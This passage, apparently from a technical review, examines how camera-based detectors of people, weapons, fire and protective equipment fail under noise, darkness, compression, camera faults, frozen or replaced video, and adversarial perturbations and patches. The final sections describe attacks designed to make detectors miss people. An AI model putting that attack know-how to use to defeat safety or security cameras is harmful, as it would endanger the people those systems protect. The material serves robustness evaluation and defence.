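The detector found only one handgun in twenty under 5% noise. Noise clearly hurts detection of handguns more than long guns, and blur and occlusion do so slightly. Darkening and shrinking reduce detection of both kinds by about the same share. Weapon size may not be the only cause of the differences, because the handgun pictures came from a research collection and the long-gun pictures mostly from stock-photo sites and image searches.

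A smaller test used another collection, with 100 pictures and 104 weapons. Without distortion, the detector did better on handguns this time, finding 75.9% of them but only 38.0% of the long guns. Corral-Sanz et al. point to the much darker backgrounds in these pictures. After nearest-neighbour shrinking, the detector found no long guns, and false positives rose from 6 to 19.

The effect of motion blur depends on the size of the object relative to the length of the smear. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the blur to the size of the frame, so at full strength the smear was 16 pixels long on SARD and 100 pixels long on HERIDAL, a set of much larger pictures taken from high altitude. Most people in both sets had bounding boxes with areas between 32² and 96² pixels. With this blur, YOLOv11's recall was 47.8% on SARD and 0.3% on HERIDAL. A supplier's result for "strong motion blur" therefore means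 little without the length of the smear and the size of the people in pixels.

### People in poor light

Low light degraded detection the most in *AegisBench*. The simulation reduces the light, adds sensor noise and shifts the colours towards blue, unlike the gamma darkening in the firearm test. Each stop of light loss halves the light. The table shows YOLOv11's results on the 1,097 people in SARD, at a fixed threshold of 0.30.

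| Loss of light | Recall (95% interval) | People missed | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 120 | 92.8% |
| 1.60 stops | 18.4% (15.7–21.2%) | 895 | 24.7% |
| 2.94 stops | 0.7% (0.3–1.2%) | 1,089 | 1.8% |
| 4.47 stops | 0.0% | 1,097 | 0.0% |

The strongest level corresponds to a dim dusk, yet Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR also found nobody, on either set of pictures.

The threshold does not cause most of this drop. Average precision, correctly calculated, cannot exceed the highest recall possible at any threshold. At the mildest level on HERIDAL, RT-DETR's mAP50 fell from 83.5% to 0.1%, so even a threshold close to zero would have found almost no one. On SARD at the same level, its recall was 26.0% and its mAP50 was 42.1%. Some correct boxes there evidently scored below the threshold, and a lower one would have included them.

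Poor light doesn't always remove the information a detector needs. On the same mildly darkened HERIDAL images in which RT-DETR found nobody, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people. Its threshold was 0.99, against 0.65 for RT-DETR, so a high threshold on one model can be more permissive in practice than a lower one on another.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 real night pictures from drones. It detected 2 of the 759 people in them. The pictures showed lit city streets rather than countryside, so the unfamiliar scenes may have caused part of the failure, but there was no daytime comparison to test this.

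The detector's usual failure on the degraded SARD images was to miss people entirely. When it found someone, its box generally stayed on the person. An operator can see that a box is in the wrong place, but a screen with no boxes looks the same whether the area is empty or the detector has missed the people in it.

### Helmets and other protective equipment

The evidence on degraded pictures of protective equipment is weaker. *Utilizing YOLOv11 for Real-Time Construction PPE Compliance Detection* (Razan, Kurnianingtyas and colleagues, 2026) tests example pictures at three levels of blur. At 20% blur, the confidence score for a hard hat fell from 0.86 to 0.82. At 50%, the score for a person fell from 0.80 to 0.38, and the detector no longer found gloves. At 70%, the person's score was 0.30, and the detector missed hard hats in several pictures. An alarm with a threshold of 0.25 would still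 report the person at 70% blur, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the person at 50%. Removing colour lowered the hard hat's score to 0.76.

These examples illustrate the mechanism well, but Razan and colleagues give no precision or recall for the blurred and grey pictures as a group. Even their overall result for normal pictures is uncertain, because the mAP50 is 81.0% in the abstract but 71.3% in the results table.

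*Robustness Evaluation of YOLOv8, YOLOv11, and YOLOv12 for Personal Protective Equipment Detection* (Mair, Heriansyah and colleagues, 2026) reports both precision and recall. The study raised and lowered colour saturation, the intensity of the colours, by 30%. For YOLOv8, precision and recall averaged over the classes were 56.4% and 53.2% with normal colours, 55.3% and 57.2% with stronger colours, and 56.0% and 53.0% with weaker ones. The changes are small, but according to the description of the method, only the training pictures were altered. If so, the study compares ways of training a detector and doesn't measure how well it performs on poor input.

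The test set also had only 50 pictures and 19 bare heads. YOLOv8 found 7 of the 19 at all three settings, a recall of 36.8% with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 59%. With a sample this small, a serious drop in recall could easily go undetected.

The low recall for bare heads deserves more attention than the colours. YOLOv8 found 79.7% of the helmets in the same pictures. Razan and colleagues also report higher recall for hard hats (85.0%) than for missing hard hats (53.8%) on normal images. An alarm for missing helmets depends on the recall for missing hard hats, but a supplier can truthfully advertise the higher recall for hard hats.

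Some systems have no separate class for bare heads. Do and Pham describe a design that looks for a matching helmet for each detected face and treats a face without one as a violation. A missed helmet therefore causes a false alarm, so blur that hides helmets but not faces would set off alarms about properly dressed workers even though the helmet detector's own precision had not changed. The system also misses a violation when it fails to detect the face of a worker without a helmet.

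### Losses that F1 and mAP hide

In the firearm test, darkening at γ = 3 and adding three black squares produced almost the same F1, 81.1% and 80.9%. The detector missed more weapons in the darkened images than in those with squares, 288 compared with 197, but produced 138 fewer false positives. A security manager who saw only the F1 scores would consider the two conditions equally harmful.

One remedy is the F2 score, which gives recall more weight:

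F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

By this measure the dark pictures score 75.3% and the pictures with three squares 80.8%, so the difference is visible. However, the factor of 4 is a convention that isn't based on the harm an injury causes, and a much larger factor might suit a site with a crushing hazard. Setting a minimum recall and then comparing false detections makes that choice explicit.

mAP can conceal even more. In the firearm test with 5% noise, the published mAP50 fell from 90.0% to 52.0%, a loss of 42%, while recall at the threshold fell by 81%. If the mAP50 were right, most of the missing weapons would still have had correct boxes with scores below 0.5, and a lower threshold would have recovered them.

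That is probably too optimistic, because the score may be partly an artefact of the calculation. YOLOv5's evaluation code extends the precision-recall curve in a straight line from the last measured point to zero precision at 100% recall. If the program had already discarded all boxes below 0.5, this line would add a large area that no detection supports. Calculating the mAP50 this way from the two classes' published precision and recall gives about 51%, very close to the published value.

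Box scores such as mAP can also make an alarm look worse than it is, because they drop when a detector misplaces a box or misses a second flame, even if the alarm still goes off. Both of Sandireddy's fire detectors had an mAP50 of only about 75%, but they separated pictures with fire or smoke from harmless ones almost perfectly.

### What a lower threshold recovers and costs

Sandireddy counted a picture as an alarm if its highest-scoring box reached the threshold, so the results are per picture. They come from the undegraded D-Fire test set.

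| Detector | Threshold | Fire or smoke pictures missed | False alarms on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.50 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.50 | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% |

The set contains 2,301 pictures with fire or smoke and 2,005 without. For YOLOv8n, the lower threshold recovers about 300 pictures of fire or smoke and adds about 34 false alarms. On this set, the gain far outweighs the added false alarms. A real camera records harmless scenes nearly all the time, so the same false-alarm rate would produce many more false alarms relative to correct ones. A later section traces how these rates affect the final alarm.

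At a threshold of 0.5, one detector misses twice as many fires as the other, so a standard value copied from another system offers little assurance. Sandireddy instead sets the threshold from labelled pictures. He sorts the scores of n pictures with fire or smoke from lowest to highest and uses the score in position

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where α is the share of misses he is willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,150 pictures and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 57th-lowest score. The typical result was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s.

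This method met its targets on average over 200 random splits of the data. At a 5% target, 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless pictures caused a false alarm, depending on the detector and on how its boxes were combined into one score. At a 1% target, the range was 6.7% to 21.9%. False alarms increase this much because the detector produces no box for some fires, even at a threshold of 0.001. The target applies only to the average over all fires, and at the 5% target both detectors missed more than 8% of the pictures that showed smoke without flames, which is often how a fire begins.

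The guarantee assumes that new pictures resemble the labelled ones. Haze or darkness that lowers the scores breaks this assumption, and the miss rate then rises above the target without any sign in the output. An installer should calibrate with pictures taken at the site in poor conditions as well as good ones. This won't help if the correct boxes are missing from the detector's output, as with RT-DETR on the darkened HERIDAL pictures.

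Stricter filters have the opposite effect, raising precision but lowering recall. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), filters for colour, confidence and size reduced the share of harmless D-Fire pictures that raised an alarm from 19.4% to 8.9%, but they also cut the share of fire and smoke pictures that did so from 89.7% to 53.6%. Precision rose from 84% to 87%, with about 210 fewer false alarms and about 830 more missed pictures. The colour filter caused more than half of the rejections of fire and smoke pictures. The system is designed to combine these filters with a check over several video frames, so these results show the risk of using the filters alone, not how well the whole system performs.

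### What a results table should contain

Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting recall and precision for each named condition at the threshold the system will use, along with a threshold-independent score. For blur and rain, they also recommend giving the image size and the typical target size in pixels. If a supplier claims to have fixed one weakness, the table should show the effect on every other condition and on real images.

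For a safety camera, the table should start with the raw TP, FP and FN counts for each class, so that a reader can recalculate every score and notice when an average hides a weak class. The class that triggers the alarm, such as "no helmet", needs its own row. Each row should give the confidence and IoU thresholds and the strength of the disturbance, in physical units where possible, such as stops of light or metres of visibility.

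The table should also give an interval for each recall figure and the number of independent scenes, since nearly identical frames add little evidence. Even a recall of 0% or 100% is uncertain. If a detector finds none of 337 people, and the people count as independent cases, its true recall could still be as high as about 0.9%.

An alarm operator would also need to know how often the detector reports a gun in a scene without one, such as an ordinary corridor. The firearm study's precision can't show this because all of its pictures contain at least one weapon. A useful table reports false detections on pictures without any target, separately for clear, dark, foggy and reflective scenes, and per camera-hour if the test uses video.

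## Camera faults, compression, lost frames and replaced video

Most of the conditions covered so far affect the light before it reaches the sensor. The camera's electronics, the encoder and the network can also degrade the picture, and someone with access to the stream can alter or replace it. Some of these changes are easy to see, but others leave sharp images from the wrong time, which the detector processes as usual.

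### Faults inside the camera

Each sensor cell measures only one of three colours. The ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring cells, a step known as demosaicing, so one faulty cell also affects the pixels around it. "Hot" pixels, which are permanently too bright, build up over a camera's life. Demosaicing and JPEG compression spread the damage from each one, and it spreads much further when two hot pixels lie within a 5 × 5 pixel area.

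Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through a vehicle camera part by part and listed 26 kinds of failure. A few, such as an image signal processor (ISP) that stops working, produce no image at all, which a computer can easily detect. Most produce an altered image, for example one with parallel bands, dead pixels or noise that the ISP failed to remove. On street pictures, some of these faults proved dangerous for the six detectors tested, while others had almost no effect. They could not rate the risk of each fault because they had no reliable data on how often it occurs.

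A benchmark published in 2024 covers sixteen faults at five severities each. Its website, *real word corruptions*, divides them into three groups:

- Camera damage: fog, a blocked lens, a faulty focus motor, and damage to the two main sensor types, CCD and CMOS.
- ISP damage: eight faults in processing steps such as demosaicing and white balance.
- Board-level damage: memory errors, cable faults and loss of synchronisation.

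Becker and colleagues reimplemented these corruptions from the published descriptions and measured their strength on COCO. The table shows eight of them. A lower PSNR and a higher LPIPS mean more damage.

| Fault | What goes wrong | PSNR at severity 1 / 3 / 5 | LPIPS at severity 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White balance | The picture takes on a colour cast | 29.9 / 28.9 / 27.3 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.10 |
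| Gamma correction | Mid-tones become too dark or too light | 14.5 / 16.6 / 11.5 | 0.07 / 0.07 / 0.22 |
| Lens obstruction | Something covers part of the view | 15.9 / 15.2 / 15.4 | 0.12 / 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Weak black-level correction | Black areas turn grey | 17.6 / 17.5 / 15.9 | 0.12 / 0.26 / 0.33 |
| Bad-pixel correction | Faulty pixels stay in the picture | 23.5 / 12.6 / 9.1 | 0.25 / 0.59 / 0.66 |
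| Colour-space conversion | The ISP translates colours wrongly between formats | 19.7 / 11.6 / 8.9 | 0.26 / 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Memory fault | Stored picture data become corrupt | 17.8 / 12.0 / 7.1 | 0.36 / 0.54 / 0.67 |
| Cable fault | Data become corrupt on the way to the computer | 32.9 / 18.1 / 12.9 | 0.03 / 0.35 / 0.59 |

The benchmark covers twelve detectors on corrupted versions of COCO and BDD100K. Faults that change the colours were especially harmful, and detectors with a high mAP on clean images could still be vulnerable. One-stage and two-stage detectors were more likely to miss objects than transformer-based ones. The paper nevertheless recommends one-stage detectors for applications that span different kinds of scene.

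The finding on colour warrants some caution because the measured strengths of the colour faults differ widely. At severity 3, the colour-space fault changes the picture drastically, while the white-balance fault hardly changes it. If the original corruptions are similar in strength, "colour changes" is too broad a category, and a slight colour cast is much less of a risk than a conversion fault. The severity levels are also irregular, since the gamma fault is much milder at severity 2, with a PSNR of 29.8, than at severity 1.

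Becker and colleagues tested YOLOv10-m and found that camera and system faults could cause abrupt failures unlike those under the standard noise, blur and weather corruptions. All these results come from still images. In video, a blocked patch of lens can hide the same object in every frame, as fog can.

### How compression removes small objects

Uncompressed colour video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 25 frames a second needs about 1,240 megabits per second, while a surveillance camera may have only 2 available. H.264, long the usual standard in surveillance, and its successor H.265 compress the video by predicting each block of the picture and storing only a rough version of the difference between the prediction and the real block.

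In an I-frame, the encoder predicts a block from neighbouring pixels in the same picture. In a P-frame, it can copy a block from an earlier frame and use a motion vector to shift it into place. B-frames can use later frames as well. H.264 uses blocks of up to 16 × 16 pixels, and H.265 uses blocks of up to 64 × 64.

The encoder then converts the difference into coefficients, numbers that describe how much coarse and fine pattern the block contains. It divides each coefficient c by a step size Δ and rounds the result, a process known as quantisation. The decoder can recover only the rounded value:

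q = round(c / Δ), c′ = q × Δ

Suppose a block has the coefficients 90, 14, −9 and 4, from coarse to fine. With a step of 10, the decoder gets back 90, 10, −10 and 0. With a step of 40, it gets back 80, 0, 0 and 0, which preserves the block's general brightness but loses the detail.

A distant worker in dull clothing produces small coefficients because he covers few pixels and differs little from the background. At a low bitrate, the encoder rounds many of them to zero. In a P-frame, it may store no difference, and the decoder repeats the block from an earlier frame. The worker can then fade into the background or seem to lag behind his real position. A van covers many blocks and has strong outlines, so more of it survives compression.

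Installers and researchers often set compression strength with the constant rate factor (CRF), which runs from 0 to 51, with higher values meaning stronger compression. The encoder varies the bitrate with the scene to keep perceived quality roughly constant. In H.264, the step size used for rounding doubles with every six-point increase in the quantiser setting. If that setting rises point for point with the CRF, raising the CRF from 22 to 47 makes the rounding about 18 times coarser.

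### Detection at different compression levels

In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) compressed 50 surveillance videos with H.264 and ran a YOLOv5 model on 5,790 labelled frames from them. The videos included day and night scenes, indoors and outdoors. Their F1 score averages the scores for people, bikes and vehicles, weighted by the number of objects in each class.

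| CRF | Average bitrate (Mb/s) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Up to CRF 37, the bitrate fell by 85% and F1 by less than one percentage point. Detection improved slightly at CRF 32, possibly because compression removed noise. Beyond CRF 37, detection became clearly worse and the bitrate fell only a little further.

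Results varied widely between scenes. At CRF 47, some videos kept reasonable F1 scores, but detection was poor in dark or unevenly lit scenes and for fast-moving objects. Detection of bikes worsened most, perhaps because their thin frames disappear easily, but bikes made up less than 5% of the labelled objects, so they had little effect on the average. Heavier compression also raised the size below which the detector tended to miss people. In the 544 × 544 input, 90% of the missed people were no larger than 112 pixels at CRF 22, compared with 166 pixels at CRF 47.

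If an installer chooses the compression level from a daytime view, the detector may miss people at night. A fixed bitrate limit can make this worse. Sensor noise in a dark scene is hard to predict from earlier frames, so it uses up bits, and the encoder has to round more coarsely to stay within the limit.

Aqqa, Mantini and Shah (2019) found much larger losses in an earlier study, *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms*. They recorded thirty uncompressed five-minute videos with a surveillance camera and compressed them at twelve combinations of CRF and maximum bitrate. The table gives the percentage loss in mAP50 at a maximum bitrate of 2 Mb/s.

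| CRF | YOLOv3 | SSD512 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| 35 | 22.6% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| 41 | 33.9% | 42.2% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| 47 | 55.4% | 69.3% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Halving the limit to 1 Mb/s raised Faster R-CNN's loss at CRF 29 from 31.5% to 38.7%. At CRF 47 it made almost no difference, presumably because most of the video was already below the limit.

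Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what each one measured. Aqqa and colleagues treated each detector's boxes on the uncompressed video as the correct answers, so a detector lost points when compression removed a box, even if that box was a false alarm. Their detectors were also trained on COCO photographs, whereas the YOLOv5 model's training data included surveillance-style footage. O'Byrne and colleagues used human labels, but their baseline was video at CRF 22, so their results don't show any loss already present at that level.

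In both studies, missed objects still appear to be the main danger. Aqqa and colleagues calculated how much correcting each type of error would improve YOLOv3's mAP under the strongest compression. Correcting misplaced boxes, wrong classes and false detections in the background would have raised it only from 44.4% to 51.1%. Nearly nine tenths of the shortfall from 100% came from objects that the detector missed or scored too low.

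Missed objects are more common in frames that score poorly for compression quality. In *Image Quality Assessment for Object Detection Performance in Surveillance Videos*, Beniwal, Mantini and Shah (2023) found that discarding the 20% of frames with the worst compression-quality scores removed about 35% of the missed objects.

These figures are dated, since the detectors are from 2020 or earlier, and CRF values for H.264 do not carry over directly to H.265. An installer can repeat the comparison with fairly little effort by recording a night scene at the site in high quality, compressing it at several levels and counting the people the installed detector finds at each level.

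### Why one lost packet can damage many frames

A network splits each compressed frame into packets, and if a packet is lost, the decoder lacks part of that frame. The next P-frame may copy blocks from the damaged area, and the frame after that may copy them again. The error can persist until the next I-frame, and motion vectors can spread it to other parts of the picture.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of packets lost, m the number of packets per frame, and k the position of a frame, counting the I-frame as 1. If every frame depends on the one before it and losses are independent, then

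probability that frame k is damaged = 1 − (1 − p)^(mk)

A 2 Mb/s stream at 25 frames a second uses about 8 packets per frame. If one packet in a thousand is lost, only 0.8% of frames lose a packet themselves, but 18% contain damage when there is an I-frame every two seconds, and 57% when there is one every ten seconds. Longer intervals between I-frames save bandwidth because I-frames are large, but they can make the video much more vulnerable to packet loss.

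The model is only a rough guide. It underestimates the damage because an I-frame needs more packets than other frames and a loss there affects the whole sequence. It also overestimates the damage, because a lost packet usually damages only part of the picture and the encoder sometimes stores a block afresh before the next I-frame. Whether a person goes undetected depends on where the damage falls. Both compression studies used intact video files, so their results don't include the effects of packet loss.

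Some connections resend lost packets, which keeps the picture intact but delays it. Others continue without them, and the decoder fills the gap, often by copying the same area from the previous frame. The filled area can look undamaged but omit anyone who has just walked into it.

### Dropped, delayed and frozen frames

When the whole picture freezes, the detector keeps returning plausible boxes for an out-of-date scene. Suppose a camera shows two workers standing outside a danger zone and then freezes for ten minutes. The detector finds both workers in all 15,000 repeated frames. A tester who labels those frames by what they show would measure 100% precision and recall, even if one of the workers had walked into the zone after the first minute. To find the error, the tester needs to know what was really happening during the freeze, for example from a second camera with a synchronised clock.

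If a camera freezes while someone is inside the danger zone, the alarm may sound continuously, so staff will soon notice. A freeze on a harmless scene is more dangerous because the alarm stays silent, as everyone expects it to.

Delay causes a smaller version of the same error. If the picture is two seconds old, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second is three metres from where the detector places him. This may not matter to a guard watching a fence, but it can determine whether a system stops a machine in time. Dropped frames leave gaps in the video, which matter most when a person is visible only briefly or when the alarm rule needs several detections in a row.

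Benchmarks rarely cover these faults. Becker and colleagues include dropped and repeated frames, irregular timing and lost I-frames in their classification, but their experiments use single images. They note that tests on sequences need measures and labels that account for time. *Benchmarking Bird's Eye View Detection Robustness to Real-World Corruptions* includes "Camera Crash" and "Frame Lost" among its eight corruptions, but it concerns 3D detection from vehicles.

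A receiver can look for timing faults in several ways, each with a gap that another may close.

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last frame arrived | A stream that has stopped | A camera that keeps sending the same picture |
| Camera timestamp against a trusted clock | Delayed or old video | An old picture with a new timestamp |
| Frame number | Missing or reordered frames | A picture that froze before the camera numbered it |
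| Comparison of successive pictures | A frozen picture | A repeated stretch of moving video |

Comparing frames can reveal frozen video because sensor noise means that two live raw images are almost never identical. Strong compression can remove that noise, so a working camera in a quiet corridor may produce several identical frames. A sensible check therefore reports a fault only after a longer run of identical frames. It also ignores any clock printed on the picture, since the digits may keep changing over a frozen scene.

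These checks also need testing, but engineers can't make an ordinary camera freeze on demand. In *How GM "breaks" camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles* (Rai, 2026), an engineering manager at General Motors describes a programmable chip that replaces a vehicle's camera. It sends valid video and can insert frozen frames, missing lines, corrupt data or connection faults at an exact frame number, so engineers can repeat the same fault after every software change. The chip sends test patterns rather than real scenes, so the tests show whether the computer detects and handles a fault, but not how many people an object detector would miss.

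### Altered and replaced video

If a stream has no authentication, the receiver cannot verify that the frames come from the camera. Someone with access to the network or the recorder could alter the pictures or replace them with other footage. The detector would process the video as usual, and its boxes and confidence scores might look normal.

Many data links carry a checksum, a short number calculated from the data that lets the receiver detect accidental damage. A checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who changes the data can calculate a new one. General Motors' test chip does this when a test requires altered data with a valid checksum.

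A digital signature closes this gap with a private key stored inside the camera. The camera calculates a hash of the video, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit changes, and signs it with this key. The receiver recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create new signatures. To reveal missing or rearranged frames, the signature must also cover the frame order, for example by including each hash in the calculation of the next.

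A valid signature does not prove that the video is live, because a replayed recording keeps its original signature. To detect replay, the signed data must include the time or a running number, which the receiver compares with a trusted clock or counter. This check is weaker than it appears if the camera gets its time from an unprotected network source.

Signing also has practical drawbacks. A recorder that recompresses the video changes the data, so the original signature no longer matches. Lost packets have the same effect, so a site with a poor network may see many failed checks without any tampering. If the camera signs whole groups of frames, the receiver must wait for each group to end before checking it. An alarm that must react within a fraction of a second would have to act on unverified frames and report a failed check afterwards. Encrypting the connection helps in the meantime,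 but it protects the video only in transit, whereas a signature can stay with a recording for years.

Even a perfect signature can reveal only changes made after the camera signs the video. It would reveal a universal perturbation like that of Jacob and colleagues if someone added the pattern after signing. It cannot show that the lens was clean, the sensor intact or the camera pointing the right way. If the picture freezes before the signing step, the camera will keep signing the same image with new timestamps. An attacker who controls the camera can make it sign false images. The video will also be correctly signed if someone holds a photograph in front of the lens or wears a pattern designed to hide them from the detector.

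## Changes designed to make a detector fail

An adversarial perturbation can remove nearly all of a detector's boxes while leaving the picture sharp, well exposed and almost unchanged to the eye. Random noise of the same strength usually has very little effect. The difference comes from how a network adds up evidence from thousands of pixels.

### Why a small computed change can outdo strong noise

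Suppose a very simple detector scores an area of the picture by multiplying each pixel value x by a fixed weight w and adding up the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It reports a person if the score is high enough. Now suppose someone may change each value by at most ε. If he knows the weights, he can lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score down, by a total of

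largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Random noise ignores the weights, so most of its effects cancel out. If each value goes up or down by ε at random, then

typical random shift = ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

A figure 30 pixels wide and 80 pixels high has 7,200 values across three colour channels. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 0.01, about 2.5 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the computed change lowers the score by 0.72, while random noise of the same size typically shifts it by about 0.008. When all weights are the same size, the ratio of these two shifts is √n for n values, or about 85 here. Random noise would have to change every value by 85% of the full brightness range to shift the score as far, and half the time it would raise the score. For a whole input of 640 × 640 pixels, the ratio is about 1,100.

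These ratios are only illustrative, because real detectors are not linear. But a network's score responds almost linearly to a small enough change in the picture. The gradient, which shows how the score responds to each pixel, then plays the role of the weights in a linear detector. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025), in *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, credit Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes one such change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes several and recalculates the gradient each time, because the gradient changes as the picture changes.

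### Three aims

An attacker may want the detector to miss objects, detect objects that are not there, or mislabel objects. Missed objects lower recall, false detections lower precision, and a wrong label, such as "helmet" for a bare head, lowers both.

The rule that triggers an alarm determines what an attack must make the detector do to silence it. An intruder alarm fails when the detector misses people. Do and Pham's helmet alarm relies on detecting faces, so it would stay silent if the detector missed the faces but would sound if it missed the helmets.

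### One pattern for a whole clip

Jacob and colleagues tried to hide objects from detectors in fixed-camera footage by adding a universal perturbation to each clip. They used three public datasets: PETS2009 (people walking outdoors), EPFL-RLC (the inside of a university building) and CW4C (a street crossing in Michigan).

AO-Exp looks for a pattern that removes boxes but has a simple structure, as measured by the nuclear norm, the sum of the pattern's singular values. Each singular value is the strength of one basic row-and-column pattern within the whole, so a low sum favours a few broad structures over scattered specks. The resulting pattern mostly altered the background, while a method that tries to change as few pixels as possible left flickering specks that followed moving objects.

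The main measure is the box ratio, the number of boxes on the altered clip divided by the number on the clean clip. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the clips of two collections. FW-Nucl and LoRa-PGD are earlier methods that Jacob and colleagues adapted to produce one pattern per clip. The percentages show how complex LoRa-PGD's patterns could be.

| Method | Box ratio, PETS2009 | Box ratio, CW4C |
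|---|---|---|
| FW-Nucl | 1.04 ± 0.25 | 0.82 ± 0.16 |
| LoRa-PGD, 10% | 0.94 ± 0.68 | 0.48 ± 0.25 |
| LoRa-PGD, 50% | 0.67 ± 0.41 | 0.41 ± 0.22 |
| LoRa-PGD, 100% | 0.63 ± 0.42 | 0.34 ± 0.20 |
| AO-Exp, simplified pattern | 0.45 ± 0.33 | 0.42 ± 0.17 |
| AO-Exp | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |

On PETS2009, AO-Exp left 6 boxes for every 100 in the clean footage, while the best earlier method left 63. AO-Exp also had the lowest ratio on EPFL-RLC. The simplified version, which keeps only the strongest basic pattern, cut the nuclear norm by more than half on both collections in the table but left far more boxes.

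A box ratio compares the detector's output with its own earlier output rather than with boxes drawn by people, so it doesn't measure recall. It also doesn't show whether the remaining boxes are in the right place. FW-Nucl's ratio of 1.04 could mean that the detector kept all its correct boxes, or that it lost them all and gained slightly more false ones than it lost.

A low ratio is more informative, because each remaining box can match at most one real object. If r is the box ratio, and R and P are recall and precision on the clean clip, then

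recall on the altered clip ≤ r × R / P

When R and P are equal, a ratio of 0.06 means that recall is at most 6%. This limit applies to all objects together, because the ratios do not separate people from vehicles or bags.

Jacob and colleagues also report an overlap score, which adds up the IoU of every clean box with every box on the altered frame. The score rises when more objects are in view and when the scene is crowded, because neighbouring boxes overlap, so it can't replace recall either.

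The method requires the detector's weights and a stationary camera. It is also sensitive to its settings, which may need adjusting for each task. The study tests only one detector, Mask R-CNN. It compares the method only with other attacks, so the tables do not show how a random pattern of the same strength would affect the detector.

The biggest gap is the lack of a test on new footage. Jacob and colleagues fitted each pattern to the frames of a clip and report no results on other frames. A real attacker would have to prepare the pattern before the footage existed. The PETS2009 and CW4C clips last only about two minutes each, so the background and the light hardly change. A harder test would fit the pattern to one day's video and apply it to the next day's, with different people and shadows and the camera's usual compression. Until someone does this, the 0.06 result measures how vulnerable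 the detector is to a pattern made for known footage, not how well an attack on a live camera would work.

### Comparing attacks with noise on the same detectors

Apostolidis and Papakostas tested YOLO versions from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on 5,000 still COCO images. They applied six corruptions and two attacks, FGSM and PGD. The last four columns of the table show how many mAP points five of the detectors lost when ε was 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range.

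| Detector | mAP, original images | mAP, resized images | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 37.1 | 33.8 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| YOLOv8x | 54.0 | 50.7 | 6.6 | 12.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| YOLO11n | 39.5 | 36.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| YOLO11x | 54.7 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| YOLOX-x | 51.1 | 35.4 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Impulse noise reduced the performance of every tested version more than either attack did. At ε = 0.01, the attacks lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. These results appear to contradict the argument from the linear score.

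The study's design explains much of this. Its "black-box" attacks did not use the weights of the detector under test. The changes were calculated on another model, which the paper does not name, so the study measures how well they carry over to the detector. PGD was weaker than FGSM, although its repeated recalculation normally makes an attack stronger when the attacker has the detector's weights. Each PGD step was also at least as large as the total change allowed, which left little room for refinement.

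The noise and the attacks also differed in strength. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most a tenth of the full range, far less than impulse noise can change the pixels it hits. The comparison does show that strong random noise can do more damage than a limited change computed for a different model.

The results also offer weak support for Apostolidis and Papakostas's main conclusion, that YOLOX is the most robust family. They resized the images before the attacks and measured losses from the resized scores. Resizing alone lowered YOLOX-x's score by 15.7 points, far more than any attack did. FGSM then lowered the resized score by 12.1% for YOLOX-x and 12.6% for YOLO11x, and PGD lowered both by about 8%.

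*DetecBench* comes closer to the worst case because its attacks, PGD and a similar method, used each detector's weights. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found no correlation between a detector's robustness to these attacks and its robustness to corruptions. For example, the one-stage detector TOOD withstood corruptions rather well, but its resistance to attack was relatively high with the Swin-B backbone and among the lowest of all with ConvNeXt-B. The evidence on correlation is limited because nearly every detector scored so low under its worst corruption that the scores varied little.

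Even these scores may be too favourable, because the benchmark used attacks that work on every type of detector, and attacks tailored to a particular design could do more harm.

### Using a pattern against a different detector

An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use needs a pattern made for one detector to work on another. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, tested this with 28 detectors, all from the YOLO family except for versions of RT-DETR. They optimised ten patches for each detector and pasted them digitally onto people in still images from COCO and the smaller INRIA Person dataset.

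Many patches greatly reduced the mAP of detectors they were not designed for. Patches made with larger models generally transferred better than those made with smaller ones, and the large versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 produced the most effective patches. Patches made with RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest versions of YOLOv8 transferred poorly. The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were also more resistant than other models to patches from outside their own families.

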